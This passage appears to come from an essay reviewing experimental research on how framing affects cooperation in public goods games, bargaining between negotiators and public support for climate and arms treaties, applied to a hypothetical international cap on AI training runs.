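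In the non-linear game, the shared account becomes less productive as it fills up. If a player keeps y tokens and contributes x, and the whole group contributes X, the player earns

400y + 80x + X(480 − X) + 400.

(The units are worth a tenth as much as in the other games.) Moving slightly more into the shared account changes the player's earnings at a rate of 160 − 2X per token, where X is the group total. This rate is positive when X is below 80 and negative when it is above 80. If the other three contribute S tokens in total, a selfish player therefore contributes 80 − S, within the limits of 0 and 60. Between those limits, the player contributes one fewer token for each extra token from the others.

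The common-pool game resembles fishing. Each token a player leaves out of the pool earns 40 units, while each token used for harvesting earns 240 units minus the total number of tokens the group uses for harvesting. This game also involves strategic substitutes, and it adds rivalry because whoever harvests most gains most from others' restraint.

Under these payoffs, cheating becomes more tempting as others hold back. Selfish players would harvest with 40 tokens each, while the group would do best with 25 each. If the other three use 40 each, a player who cuts back from 40 to 25 loses 225 units. If the other three have already cut back to 25, a selfish player would use all 60 tokens and earn 6,300 units, compared with 4,900 for using 25. A player who holds back then gives up 1,400 units, about six times the loss when the others use 40.

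Isaksen and colleagues compared the three games on a scale where 0% is what selfish players would do and 100% is what would be best for the group.

| | Linear game | Non-linear game | Common-pool game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 108 | 48 | 156 |
| Cooperation, positive frame | 46% | 21% | −3% |
| Cooperation, negative frame | 26% | 18% | −13% |

The positive frame clearly raised cooperation only in the linear game. In the common-pool game, students under both frames harvested slightly more on average than selfish players would be expected to. The ten-point gap between the frames was just significant in one statistical test (p = 0.049), but not in another that allowed for group members influencing each other (p = 0.123). The gap also appeared only from the fourth round. If the wording had changed what students expected from one another, the gap should have appeared immediately.

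Andreoni's explanation doesn't fit this pattern well, since people who enjoy doing good should respond to the positive frame in all three games. The expectations explanation fits better. Suppose a positive description leads a player in the non-linear game to expect 75 tokens from the other three instead of 60. A player who wants to match the others' average would raise their contribution from 20 tokens to 25, while a selfish player would cut theirs from 20 to 5. Someone halfway between the two would go from 20 to 15, so the positive description would reduce that person's contribution. In the linear game, the selfish choice is zero whatever the others contribute, so a change in expectations affects contributions only through the wish to match others.

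The students' behavior from round to round fits this account fairly well. In the linear game, when the rest of the group became 10 points more cooperative, a player typically became about 1.4 points more cooperative in the next round. In the non-linear game, players showed no clear response. In the common-pool game, they became about 2 points less cooperative, though only after two rounds.

The non-linear result is the weakest part of the study. It rests on 12 groups, and its margin of error includes a 30-point drop in cooperation under the negative frame, which is larger than the drop in the linear game. The contrast is clearer in tokens, where the positive frame raised cooperation by about 12 per player in the linear game, one in the non-linear game and one and a half in the common-pool game. Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (1999) found a framing effect in a non-linear game where the non-linear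 payoff came from the private account, so other people's contributions did not change the incentive to contribute. That suggests the effect disappears because of strategic substitutes and not simply because the payoffs are complicated.

Wording can still raise cooperation when choices are strategic substitutes. In Ellingsen and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the choices are substitutes because defecting gains a player 15 kronor if the other defects and 30 if the other cooperates, yet the community name still raised cooperation. Whether wording works probably depends on how fast the temptation to defect grows compared with how strongly people want to return cooperation. A name could still work when the temptation doubled, but apparently not when it grew sixfold.

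If AI restraint works like the common-pool game, which is disputed, a speech convincing one company that its rivals will hold back could make racing ahead look more attractive. Isaksen and colleagues suggest pairing positive wording with arrangements that offset this temptation, such as taking turns or agreeing on a plan. The technology-sharing clause in the earlier example would also offset it.

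### Does the effect last?

A treaty has to work for years, so wording that increases cooperation only at the signing is of little use. In linear public goods games, the effect of positive wording has lasted as long as anyone has measured it, about ten rounds. The gap in cooperation between the frames did not close in Andreoni's game or in Isaksen and colleagues' linear game.

Bernold and colleagues found that contributions under different game names diverged over repeated rounds. They had 188 participants in Zurich play a public goods game called the "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" or "Game". When people played once, the name had no significant effect on what they contributed or expected from others. They then played ten rounds with changing partners. First-round contributions were again similar, but over all ten rounds people contributed an average of 11.2 of their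 20 points under the community name, 8.3 under the neutral name and 7.4 under the Wall Street name.

Contributions stayed high under the community name mostly because of people who had already shown, in a separate test, that they cared about others' earnings. These people contributed 76% of their points in the first round and 67% in the last. More selfish participants reduced their contributions under every name. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the community name encouraged generous people to keep acting on their values even when others did not. In this explanation, what people want matters more than it did in the Stockholm experiments. But there were only two sessions for each name, and players within a session kept meeting one another, so one session with unusually low contributions could account for much of the gap between names.

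The effect faded quickly in a much larger experiment with AI persuaders. For *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people online to play five rounds in groups of five. Each player received 10 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute toward preventing an imaginary flood. If the group contributed at least 30 tokens, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost everything for that round.

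Some players just chose how much to contribute. Others made a first choice, then either read a short message in favor of high contributions or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, after which they could change their choice. Some assistants argued for contributing more and some for contributing less. Half of each group tailored their arguments to the player's attitude to other people's earnings. For example, they might talk to a cooperative player about duty to the group, but tell an individualistic player that contributing was insurance for their own money.

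| | Average contribution, out of 10 | Targets met, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No message | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| Short message | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| Cooperative AI, general arguments | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored arguments | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| Selfish AI, general arguments | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored arguments | 5.41 | 2.04 |

In the first round, the cooperative assistants raised contributions, and tailored arguments worked best. The cooperative assistants' effect then faded, although players kept chatting with them in every round. The selfish assistants lowered contributions throughout the game. The assistants could also discuss strategy and recommend specific amounts, so the experiment didn't test wording alone.

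The rules of the game may explain some of the fading. If the other four players contribute a total of 24 tokens, a player who adds 6 meets the target and keeps 4, while a player who adds nothing has a 20% chance of keeping 10, or 2 on average. If the other four contribute 30, a player who adds nothing is certain to keep 10. Once the group is above the target, each player can therefore give less as the others give more. Players saw the group's total after each round and could trim their contributions. One told an assistant, "since it was 31 last time at 8, 7 may still work".

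The tailored arguments had a more lasting effect on one group. Individualistic players who heard the cooperative version contributed significantly more over the whole game than those who heard nothing. This gives some support for presenting restraint as benefiting the party that practises it, though it comes from one subgroup in one experiment. The insurance argument was also true in this game, where every player knew the size of the risk and the contribution needed to remove it.

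Møller and colleagues conclude that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation. The comparison was slightly uneven because the selfish assistants typically suggested cutting a contribution by two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested adding about one. Players who received no message also contributed slightly more than the 6 tokens each that the group needed, so the cooperative assistants had little room to raise contributions usefully. Even so, an opponent of an AI agreement who tells each side it can safely do less may have an easier job than a supporter who asks each side to do more.

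## Do negotiators reach better agreements when they see gains instead of losses?

In the games described so far, the experimenter set the terms and the players decided only how much to cooperate. Two governments discussing a cap on AI would also have to agree on how high to set it, who inspects what and when it starts. A minister who sees every concession as a sacrifice might win better terms or might fail to reach an agreement, as bargaining experiments have found both outcomes.

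### Why losses make negotiators stubborn

Like the loss-averse minister in the earlier example, a negotiator who counts concessions as losses may refuse a deal that would leave them better off overall. At the average loss weight of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found, such a negotiator wants to gain nearly twice as much as they give up. Two such negotiators can't both get that when they are haggling over a single issue, such as price.

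Attitudes to risk also make negotiators who see losses less likely to agree, because accepting an offer is certain and holding out is a gamble. *Negotiating Rationally* (Neale and Bazerman, 1992) gives the example of workers who earn $15 an hour, demand $19 and are offered $17. The offer is a gain of $2 compared with their current wage and a loss of $2 compared with their demand. If holding out gives them an even chance of $19 or $15, it is also worth $17 on average. People tend to take a sure gain but to gamble when they face a sure loss, as they did in Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem. Workers who compare the offer with their demand are therefore more likely to hold out than those who compare it with their current wage.

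Owning something can also set the reference point. Neale and Bazerman describe an experiment in which people who were given a coffee mug asked a median price of $7.12 to sell it. Buyers valued the mug at $2.88, and people who chose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. The owners and the choosers faced the same decision between a mug and money, but the owners saw giving up the mug as a loss. A company may likewise want much more compensation for withdrawing a model it has built than for not building it. If so, limits should be easier to negotiate before the model exists, unless the company already thinks of the planned model as its own.

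### The founding experiments

Neale and Bazerman published one of the first tests in 1985. Participants played management or labor negotiators who had to settle five issues. The researchers told half of them that any concession from their initial offer was a loss to the people they represented, and the other half that any improvement on the current contract was a gain. The negotiators who heard about gains conceded more, reached more agreements and thought the outcomes were fairer.

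These instructions may have changed more than the reference point. A negotiator told that concessions are losses to union members could reasonably conclude that the members want a tough negotiator.

A second experiment from the same year, by Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale, used a more neutral difference in framing. Participants bought and sold refrigerators in a simulated market. Neale and Bazerman illustrate the difference with a wholesaler negotiating an $8,000 sale to a buyer who wants the wholesaler to cover $2,000 of expenses. The wholesaler can try to increase the $6,000 net profit or reduce the $2,000 of expenses, and each dollar saved has the same effect either way. Traders who thought about profit conceded more and completed significantly more deals. They made less on each deal than traders who thought about expenses, but their total profit was higher because they closed more deals.

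*Integrative Bargaining in a Competitive Market*, an early version of the study, reports that traders who could bargain with as many competitors as they liked in a fixed time found more mutually beneficial deals as they gained experience. Traders who could close a deal only if it met a moderately difficult profit target also made more per deal. A negotiator who thinks in gains might therefore avoid giving too much away by setting a firm minimum beforehand.

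Market traders who lose a sale can look for another partner, but two governments that fail to agree on an AI cap may have no substitute for each other, so failure would hurt them more than it hurt the refrigerator traders. This difference favors gain framing, provided that both sides adopt it.

Getting both sides to see a deal as a gain is difficult. Neale and Bazerman point out that a reference point that makes a deal look like a gain to one party will often make it look like a loss to the other. They suggest that a mediator meet each party separately and describe the deal differently to each, while stressing what both could lose if the dispute continues. This is harder to do in public, because a minister's speech to parliament will also reach the other government.

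### When one side counts gains and the other counts losses

A loss frame can help the negotiator who has it. Bottom and Studt (1993) and several later researchers paired negotiators who counted gains with negotiators who counted losses, and those who counted losses did better, according to the review in Trötschel and Gollwitzer's (2006) *Implementation intentions and the willful pursuit of prosocial goals in negotiations*. In experiments that Olekalns published in 1997, loss-framed negotiators took particular advantage of their partners when instructions encouraged both to care about the other side.

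A government whose negotiators follow the advice to think in terms of mutual gains may therefore get an agreement on worse terms if its rival's negotiators treat every concession as a loss.

The evidence conflicts on what happens when both sides see losses instead of gains. Olekalns found in 1994 that cooperative pairs earned less together under a loss frame than under a gain frame. Carnevale, De Dreu and colleagues found in the same year that cooperative pairs under a loss frame were more likely to find agreements that served both sides. Stubbornness could have either effect. Negotiators who refuse to give way will probably reach deadlock if they don't care about the other side, but if they want the other side to do well, they have to look for something else to trade. In a meta-analysis that Trötschel and Gollwitzer cite, negotiators earned the most together when they cared about each other's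 results and resisted making concessions, which supports this explanation.

De Dreu and colleagues found in 1994 that negotiators take on the frame their counterpart uses, as Majer (2017) reports in *On Losing Grip and Keeping Sight*. A minister who complains to voters about what the country is giving up could therefore lead the other government to focus on its own losses.

### Offers and requests

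Someone proposing a trade can emphasize what they would give or what they would get. For example, "I offer you my tigers for your polar bears" and "I request your polar bears for my tigers" describe the same exchange. *Procedural Frames in Negotiations* (2015), by Trötschel, Loschelder and colleagues, compared these two framings in eight experiments with a total of 652 participants.

In one experiment, students imagined buying or selling four used household appliances. Sellers proposed an average of €244 when they completed sentences like "I offer the washing machine for a price of €___", and €208 when the sentences began "I request a price of €___". Buyers proposed €148 when they offered money and €168 when they requested the appliance. Buyers and sellers both proposed prices that were better for themselves when the wording drew attention to what they would give up.

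The effect reversed for people receiving proposals. Other students judged proposals with identical prices and rated their willingness to make a deal at 4.5 out of 7 for offers and 3.6 for requests. An offer directs the listener's attention to what they will get, and a request to what they will lose.

Four more experiments had pairs bargain with each other while the researchers drew both people's attention to the same side's property.

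| What the pairs traded | Pairs | How the researchers drew attention to one side's property | Share of the profit for that side | Share for the other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fantasy cards (fourth graders) | 26 | "I'll give you" or "I'll take" | 52% | 48% |
| Oranges for money | 36 | "I offer" or "I request" | 57% | 43% |
| Oranges for money | 44 | Only the price, or only the number of oranges, was negotiable | 54% | 46% |
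| Zoo animals | 35 | One zoo's animals came first in every proposal | 53% | 47% |

The shares come from averaging the results for the two roles in each experiment. The children's result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In the zoo experiment, managers whose animals came first gave up about €14 of value per proposal, compared with €66 to €78 for the other managers.

These experiments can't show that one wording produces better agreements overall. The total profit was fixed and every student pair reached a deal, so the wording only changed who got more. The researchers also left open what would happen if both sides made offers, or both made requests, in a negotiation where they could increase the total. Each side would then be stubborn at some point in every round, which might lead to more deadlocks or more inventive deals.

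Wording may matter most in the opening proposal. Negotiators who make the first proposal usually gain an advantage, because the other side's reply tends to stay close to the first number. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* (2019), by Majer, Loschelder and colleagues, found across five experiments that this advantage appeared when the proposal was worded as an offer, but disappeared or even reversed when it was worded as a request.

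Majer describes an experiment from an earlier version of the work in which 99 craftspeople, with about 15 years of negotiating experience on average, imagined buying a boat engine. They countered with an average of €21,562 when the supplier offered the engine for €26,800, but €19,689 when the supplier requested €26,800 for the engine. With a more moderate opening price of €23,200, the wording made no significant difference.

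In another experiment, 81 pairs of students traded shares for money and had €2.90 of profit to divide. First movers earned €1.88 when they opened with an offer and €1.14 when they opened with a request. This effect is much larger than those in the table, and wording may not explain all of it, because the researchers also fixed the quantity of one side's resource. First movers could vary only what they gave in one version and only what they received in the other.

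If these results carry over to governments, a state that wants a reciprocal cap should open with "we offer to limit our training runs in return for limits on yours" rather than "we ask you to limit your training runs, and will limit ours in return". The second version leads the other government to think first about the models it won't be able to train.

### How a trade can benefit both sides

A change of wording cannot by itself increase a fixed amount of profit. In integrative bargaining, the parties can increase the total by trading issues that they value differently. Suppose countries A and B must settle the inspection rules and starting date of an AI agreement. Getting its way on the inspection rules is worth 40 points to A and 10 to B, while getting its way on the starting date is worth 10 to A and 40 to B.

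| How they settle | Country A | Country B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They split the difference on both issues | 20 + 5 = 25 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 50 |
| Each gets its way on the issue it values more | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Each gets its way on the issue it values less | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Splitting both issues looks fair and gives each country 25 points instead of nothing, so a minister could honestly call it a mutual gain. But each country would get 15 points more by trading, whatever they call the agreement. Talk of mutual gains helps here only if it prompts the negotiators to ask which issues matter most to the other side.

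The reference point can still determine whether negotiators accept a trade once they find it. Suppose A values the two issues at 32 and 18 points, and B values them at 18 and 32. They have provisionally agreed to split both, which again gives each side 25. Then someone suggests a trade in which each side gets all of the issue it values more, for 32 points each. A negotiator who now treats the compromise as the reference point sees a gain of 16 on one issue and a loss of 9 on the other. With the usual weight on losses, the trade is worth 16 − (9 × 1.955) = −1.6, so the negotiator refuses an extra 7 points. A negotiator who compares both packages with having no agreement sees only gains and chooses 32 over 25. In the original example, even a loss-averse negotiator would accept the trade, because each side gains 20 points and gives up only 5.

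Wanting to cooperate may not be enough to make people look for such trades. Trötschel and Gollwitzer gave some negotiators the goal of cooperating, and had some of these also make a plan in the form "if this situation arises, I will do that". Pairs who count losses usually earn less together than pairs who count gains, but this disadvantage disappeared when they had both the goal and the plan. Negotiators with plans were also more likely to make larger concessions on the issues that mattered less to them. In another of the experiments, pairs represented neighboring countries dividing a disputed island, and one side counted gains while the other counted losses. Agreements favored the side counting losses unless negotiators had both a goal of fairness and a plan.

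Telling a delegation "if they reject our inspection rules, ask what they would want in return for accepting them" may therefore help more than writing a preamble about partnership.

### Assuming that the other side's gain is a loss

Many negotiators never look for a trade because they assume there is none. Thompson and Hastie (1990) asked people about the other side's interests before, during and after a negotiation in which both could benefit. About two thirds first assumed the other side's interests were completely opposed to their own. Those who discovered their mistake early tended to earn more.

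Schweitzer (2005) contrasts competitively framed negotiators, who see a dispute in which one party gains at the other's expense, with cooperatively framed negotiators, who see a chance to benefit both. Describing an AI agreement as a mutual gain could help most by correcting a false belief that one side can gain only at the other's expense. But that belief can be true where governments care about their lead over a rival.

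The same assumption can make people reject a proposal because of who made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. During the Cold War, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians to judge a plan for large cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The terms were identical, but the supposed author varied. Among people told the plan was President Reagan's, 90% thought it favored the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

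Some suspicion is reasonable, because a rival is unlikely to propose a plan that harms its own interests. But a plan that is good for the Soviet Union can also be good for the United States, since both would benefit from avoiding nuclear war. Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross (2002) found a similar reaction among Israeli Jews, who rated an actual Israeli peace proposal less favorably when they thought Palestinians had written it.

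A rival's claim that an AI cap will benefit everyone may therefore persuade few people, however well it is worded. Support for the plan was only ten points lower when it was attributed to unnamed analysts instead of Reagan, so having a neutral group draft the terms may help. However, Ross surveyed pedestrians, and professional negotiators may rely less on a plan's source because they can check its details themselves.

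### Do the laboratory effects carry over?

Research on pay offers the best reason for caution about applying these results to governments. An employer can promise workers a bonus for reaching a target, or pay it in advance and take it back from those who miss the target. Workers earn the same for the same performance under both contracts, but the second presents failure as a loss. This research is about effort rather than bargaining, but it also relies on the idea of loss aversion.

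*A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (2022) pooled the experiments. Loss framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory and by 0.02 in the field. The laboratory effect would lift an average worker above about 63% of workers on the ordinary contract, compared with about 51% for the field effect.

A new laboratory experiment, designed to avoid the weaknesses of earlier ones, found an effect of only 0.12, which suggests that the artificiality of laboratories does not explain the gap. The researchers think the gap may come from laboratory studies that were too small and from journals favoring positive results. In the new experiment, they could detect an increase in productivity only among the roughly 20% of workers who preferred the loss-framed contract.

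Much of the bargaining evidence comes from small samples. The live experiments on offers and requests in the earlier table had between 26 and 44 pairs each, and estimates from samples that small often shrink when researchers repeat the experiments with more people. Experience may not protect negotiators from framing, since the craftspeople responded to a change of wording after 15 years of practice. But they were replying once to an imaginary supplier. A delegation negotiating an AI treaty would have months to compare drafts, and colleagues at home who could work out what each clause was worth.

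## Do messages about benefits raise public support for treaties?

Negotiators would have months to study an AI treaty, but most voters would hear about it only from politicians and the news, so wording could matter more to the public. Most survey experiments on this question are about climate change, where, as with AI safety, each country bears the burden of its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone else. Describing the same policy differently has usually raised support only slightly, while changing what a treaty costs or how many countries join has had much larger effects.

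### The case for talking about benefits

Action on climate change can have benefits besides a cooler planet, such as new industries or cleaner air. For *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2015), Bain, Milfont and colleagues asked 6,196 people in 24 countries, mostly students, to imagine their country's future after such action. People who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring and moral society, were more willing to support green politicians, save energy at home and donate part of a possible $150 prize. These links were about as strong as the link between willingness to act and believing that climate change is important. They also appeared among the 908 participants who doubted that climate change is real. Expecting less pollution and disease, which campaigners often mention, had the weakest links to willingness to act overall.

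This is encouraging for anyone who wants to win over skeptics, but Bain and colleagues didn't test a message. People may expect wider benefits from climate policy because they already like it, in which case telling others about those benefits might not change their minds. The researchers also recommend designing policies to deliver these benefits, which goes beyond framing. An AI cap would be awkward to promote this way, because its opponents would accuse it of slowing the economic and scientific progress that the message promised.

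In *The Effect of Framing and Normative Messages in Building Support*, Hurlstone, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested a change in presentation. They built on an older finding about a scarce model of car. When a dealer added a $200 surcharge, 71% of people called it unacceptable, but when the dealer removed a $200 discount, 58% called it fair. Loss aversion can explain this if people see the surcharge as a loss and the missing discount as a smaller gain.

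In their experiments, Australians chose how far their country should cut its carbon emissions, from nothing to 50%. Some saw a graph of how much lower average income would be in 2020 than without the cuts. Others saw a graph of income rising from $50,400, its level at the time, but by less than it would without the cuts. Each cut cost the same in both graphs.

The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, calculated from the published test results. A positive number means that people who saw income rising more slowly chose larger cuts.

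| Participants | Information about other people's choices | Effect of the "slower growth" graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 psychology students | None | 0.41 |
| About 600 adults | None | 0.27 |
| About 600 adults | How large a cut the students had chosen | 0.03 |

An effect of 0.27 would put the average person who saw the "slower growth" graph above about 61% of those who saw the "loss" graph. That is a respectable effect for a change in how a graph is drawn. But it disappeared among adults who could see what others had chosen, because seeing those choices led people in the loss group to accept larger cuts and made little difference to the rest. Real voters usually have some idea of what other people think, so the last row may be the most realistic.

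Some of the effect may have come from information instead of loss aversion. About a quarter of Australians wrongly believed that cutting emissions would push incomes below their current level, and only the "slower growth" graph corrected this mistake. The earlier line "We will train larger models than we do today" could correct a similar mistake about an AI cap, if the cap really would allow larger models.

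### Messages that did little

Messages about benefits did seem to work in an earlier experiment by Bain. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reused some of Bain's wording in two experiments with nearly 1,700 Americans. Participants read that climate policy would reduce the risks of climate change, help the economy, build a stronger community or improve health. They then answered questions about their support for government policy and their willingness to act themselves.

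None of the alternative messages reliably raised support more than the usual one about climate risk, even among climate skeptics. In the first experiment, some of the estimated effects on people who didn't consider climate change serious were fairly large and the opposite of what was intended, but they weren't statistically significant.

These experiments can't rule out a small benefit. If each one divided its participants evenly among four messages, only about 200 people read each message. A comparison of two groups that size will often miss an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about the size of the effect Hurlstone and colleagues found among adults who had no information about others' choices. Bernauer and McGrath compared their messages with a conventional argument for climate policy rather than with no message, so their result suggests that different good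 arguments work about equally well. That is less discouraging than finding that arguments have no effect.

*Factors and framing effects in support for net zero policies* had a larger British sample, of roughly 2,800 people, and a control group that read no argument. Messages about climate, health or the economy changed average support for three of eight policies. All three messages raised support for electric vehicle subsidies. The health and economic messages raised support for environmental pricing, and the health message raised support for sustainable pensions. No message significantly changed support for meat taxes, a frequent-flyer levy or phasing out boilers. Even for electric vehicles, the message people read explained only 1.5% of the variation in their answers.

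The largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 of the ways experts had proposed to encourage climate action, using 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Some participants, for example, wrote a letter to a member of a future generation, while others read about the scientific consensus or read material meant to make climate change feel closer to home. A control group read a literary passage.

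The letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Average support was already about 72, which left limited room for improvement. The letter worked on almost everyone, including most skeptics, while the other methods did little to raise skeptics' support. A method that aroused negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percentage points, but reduced policy support among skeptics.

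None of the 11 methods used a message about jobs or health, so the tournament doesn't directly test Bain's idea. The closest to a "mutual gains" message was an appeal to join in and work together. It slightly reduced policy support among people with moderate belief in climate change, and made the strongest skeptics up to 12 points less willing to share information. People who don't accept that there is a shared problem may be irritated by an invitation to help solve it. A government could get the same reaction if it promoted an AI treaty to people who don't think the danger is real.

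Vlasceanu and colleagues also let participants complete up to eight pages of a dull number-checking task, and paid for one tree for each page completed. None of the methods increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. The methods that reduced it also took longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience. After adjusting for time, the researchers found that five methods had a positive effect. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which reports a more recent tournament, identified some strategies that changed behavior, but telling people about their own carbon footprint was not one of them.

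### Changing the terms of the treaty

A second group of experiments keeps the style of the description fixed and changes what the treaty does. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, surveyed 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. (The final version appeared in 2013 as *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*.) Each person compared four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose one from each pair. A computer set the terms of each agreement at random, including its cost to households, the number of members and the penalty for missing a target. Because the terms varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

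| Change in the agreement | Change in the chance that people chose it, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of national income | −10 |
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 2% of national income | About −25 |
| Members rise from 20 countries to 80 | +9 |
| Members rise from 20 countries to 160 | +15 |
| Medium penalty instead of none | −2 |
| High penalty instead of none | −5 |

The cost increase in the first row would roughly double an American household's monthly payment, to $107. If the effects simply add up, expanding the agreement from 20 countries to 160 would more than offset this increase, but it would not offset an increase to 2%. People also preferred, by about 5 to 7 points, agreements that required poor countries to contribute something over those in which only rich countries paid.

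A low penalty, about $11 a month for an American household, raised support slightly, mainly in France and Germany, but people's tolerance for penalties was limited. The high penalty was about $43 a month. People also liked having an independent commission check whether countries kept their promises. In the Nottingham game, punishment did more for cooperation than any change in how the game was described, so the penalties most likely to make an AI treaty work might also be the hardest for a government to defend at home. Independent inspectors look easier to promote.

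These figures describe choices between two agreements, and someone who dislikes both still has to pick one. Bechtel and Scheve therefore also asked how people would vote on each agreement in a referendum. Jordan (2013) reports in *A new approach to making climate treaties work* that changing an agreement's design could raise American support from 29% to 47% and turn majority opposition into majority support in the other three countries.

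Cost matters as much outside climate policy. In *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, 1,751 Americans chose between imaginary agreements to vaccinate the world against COVID-19. Raising the cost from $1 to $5 per household reduced the chance that people chose an agreement by 7 percentage points, and raising it to $20 reduced it by 18. Even at $20 each, American households would have contributed about $2.4 billion of the estimated $50 billion needed.

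This doesn't show that content is ten times as powerful as wording, because a researcher can make a treaty as expensive as they like, whereas a message can only be so persuasive. Listing the terms also makes people pay attention to them. Voters who hear one sentence about a treaty on the news may not learn its cost, in which case the cost can't affect their support. Still, a minister who can lower an agreement's cost or persuade more countries to join should expect this to raise public support more than a better speech would.

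### Do people want their country to match what others do?

The minister in the earlier example told parliament that the country would accept a cap "because the other side will do the same". This is partly a claim about fairness and partly a claim that the cap will work. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) tested how much such a claim helps in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*. They asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain whether they approved of their country introducing a carbon tax. They told half of them, as part of the question, that other major economies would introduce one too.

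Support for the tax was 53% when the country acted alone and 59% when other countries joined in. The researchers also told some people that most experts expected the tax to prevent most climate damage, and told others that it would prevent only a little.

| What people read about the tax | Support if the country acts alone | Support if other major economies act too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about its effects | 53% | 59% |
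| It will prevent most of the damage | 57% | 62% |

People who read that the tax would do little were no more willing to support it when other countries joined, so part of the appeal of acting together is that it seems more likely to succeed. That can't be the only reason, because other countries' participation still raised support by five points when people already believed the tax would work. Participants also thought the costs would be shared more fairly if several countries acted.

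In the first column, a single sentence about what experts expected raised support for acting alone by four points. That is a larger effect than most of the messages in the climate tournament had, though the sentence gave people a new reason to think the tax was worthwhile rather than just redescribing it.

In a second experiment, which also included Americans, people chose between pairs of policies that specified what both their own country and other major economies would do. High costs at home reduced support by 17 points, and high costs in other countries reduced it by about a third as much. This is odd if people want the other side of a treaty to pay as much as possible. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that people may expect pressure to match the other countries' spending, or may dislike seeing foreigners made poorer. But support rose by about five points when other countries put at least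 60% of their climate spending into cutting emissions. It may therefore be better to tell voters what other countries will achieve than to stress that everyone is making sacrifices, even when that is true.

In other surveys, people seem to hardly care what other countries do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analyzed a 2009 poll in the United States and 12 European countries. On average, 79% said their country, or European countries in general, should do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, while 21% wanted to match what others did. In a separate poll of 16 rich and poor countries, 86% favored action whether or not other countries reached an agreement.

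I think these results conflict less than they seem to, since other countries' participation can raise support for a treaty by six points even if only a fifth of people make their support depend on it. The poll questions also left out costs, which makes "as much as it can" a more attractive answer.

People may be willing to go first in principle and still prefer company when the bill arrives.

Tingley and Tomz found more support for putting pressure on others. Many people supported economic sanctions against heavy polluters and were willing to shame them publicly, especially when the polluter had broken a treaty. This seems to conflict with the dislike of high penalties in Bechtel and Scheve's experiment, unless people imagined sanctions punishing other countries but penalties being paid by their own household. Reciprocity also influences opinion outside climate policy, for example on whether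 to let foreign companies invest in one's own country.

A conditional promise may also do little to win over the public on the other side. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions and found that only unconditional pledges by one country increased support for ambitious policy in others. A government that wants an AI cap can protect itself from being exploited by offering to limit its training runs only if the other country does the same, but adopting a limit unconditionally may win more support from foreign voters.

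### Who endorses the treaty

Voters rarely know enough about an arms control treaty to judge it for themselves. Just before the US Senate's December 2010 vote on New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, 83% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, cite this poll and argue that most legislators are also poorly informed, so they look to colleagues who specialize in defense. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model and the history of four treaties, not from a survey experiment.

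In the model, a politician's satisfaction depends on military spending at home (d) and in the rival country (f), both as shares of national resources:

(1 − d) + g × d / (d + f).

The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the advantage that comes from being better armed. Hawks have a high g, which means they care more about that advantage. Suppose both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would reduce this to 0.1. With g set at 0.45 for a dove and 1.25 for a hawk, the formula gives these results:

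| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the home country cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |
| Hawk | 1.425 | 1.525 | 1.317 |

A hawk prefers the treaty only if the rival complies, so a hawk's support is good evidence that the treaty is safe. Other legislators can't learn from a dove's support whether the rival will comply, because a dove prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats. A dovish president who calls a treaty a gain for both countries may therefore persuade nobody, even if the president is sincere.

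A dovish president can win a hawk's endorsement by making concessions on other issues, and the endorsement can remain credible even if everyone knows about the deal. Suppose the hawk is in the opposition and gains 0.15 from denying the president a victory. The hawk then needs a concession worth at least 0.05 to endorse a treaty that the rival will honor, and one worth about 0.26 to endorse a treaty that the rival will break. The president gains 0.1 from the first treaty and only 0.025 from the second. If the president loses as much from a concession as the hawk gains, the deal is worthwhile only for the treaty that the rival will honor.

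The history of US arms treaties with Moscow broadly fits this theory. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting theirs ratified. Jimmy Carter came close to winning support for a treaty by promising more defense spending, before a series of crises made the Soviet Union look too dangerous. Barack Obama got New START through the Senate after agreeing to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal. Four treaties are too few to prove the theory, and presidents differ in many ways besides hawkishness. But survey experiments in *New Experiments Reveal Hawkdom's Surprising Domestic Edge in Foreign Policy* also found that hawkish leaders had an advantage at home when they sought better relations with a rival, whether or not the effort succeeded.

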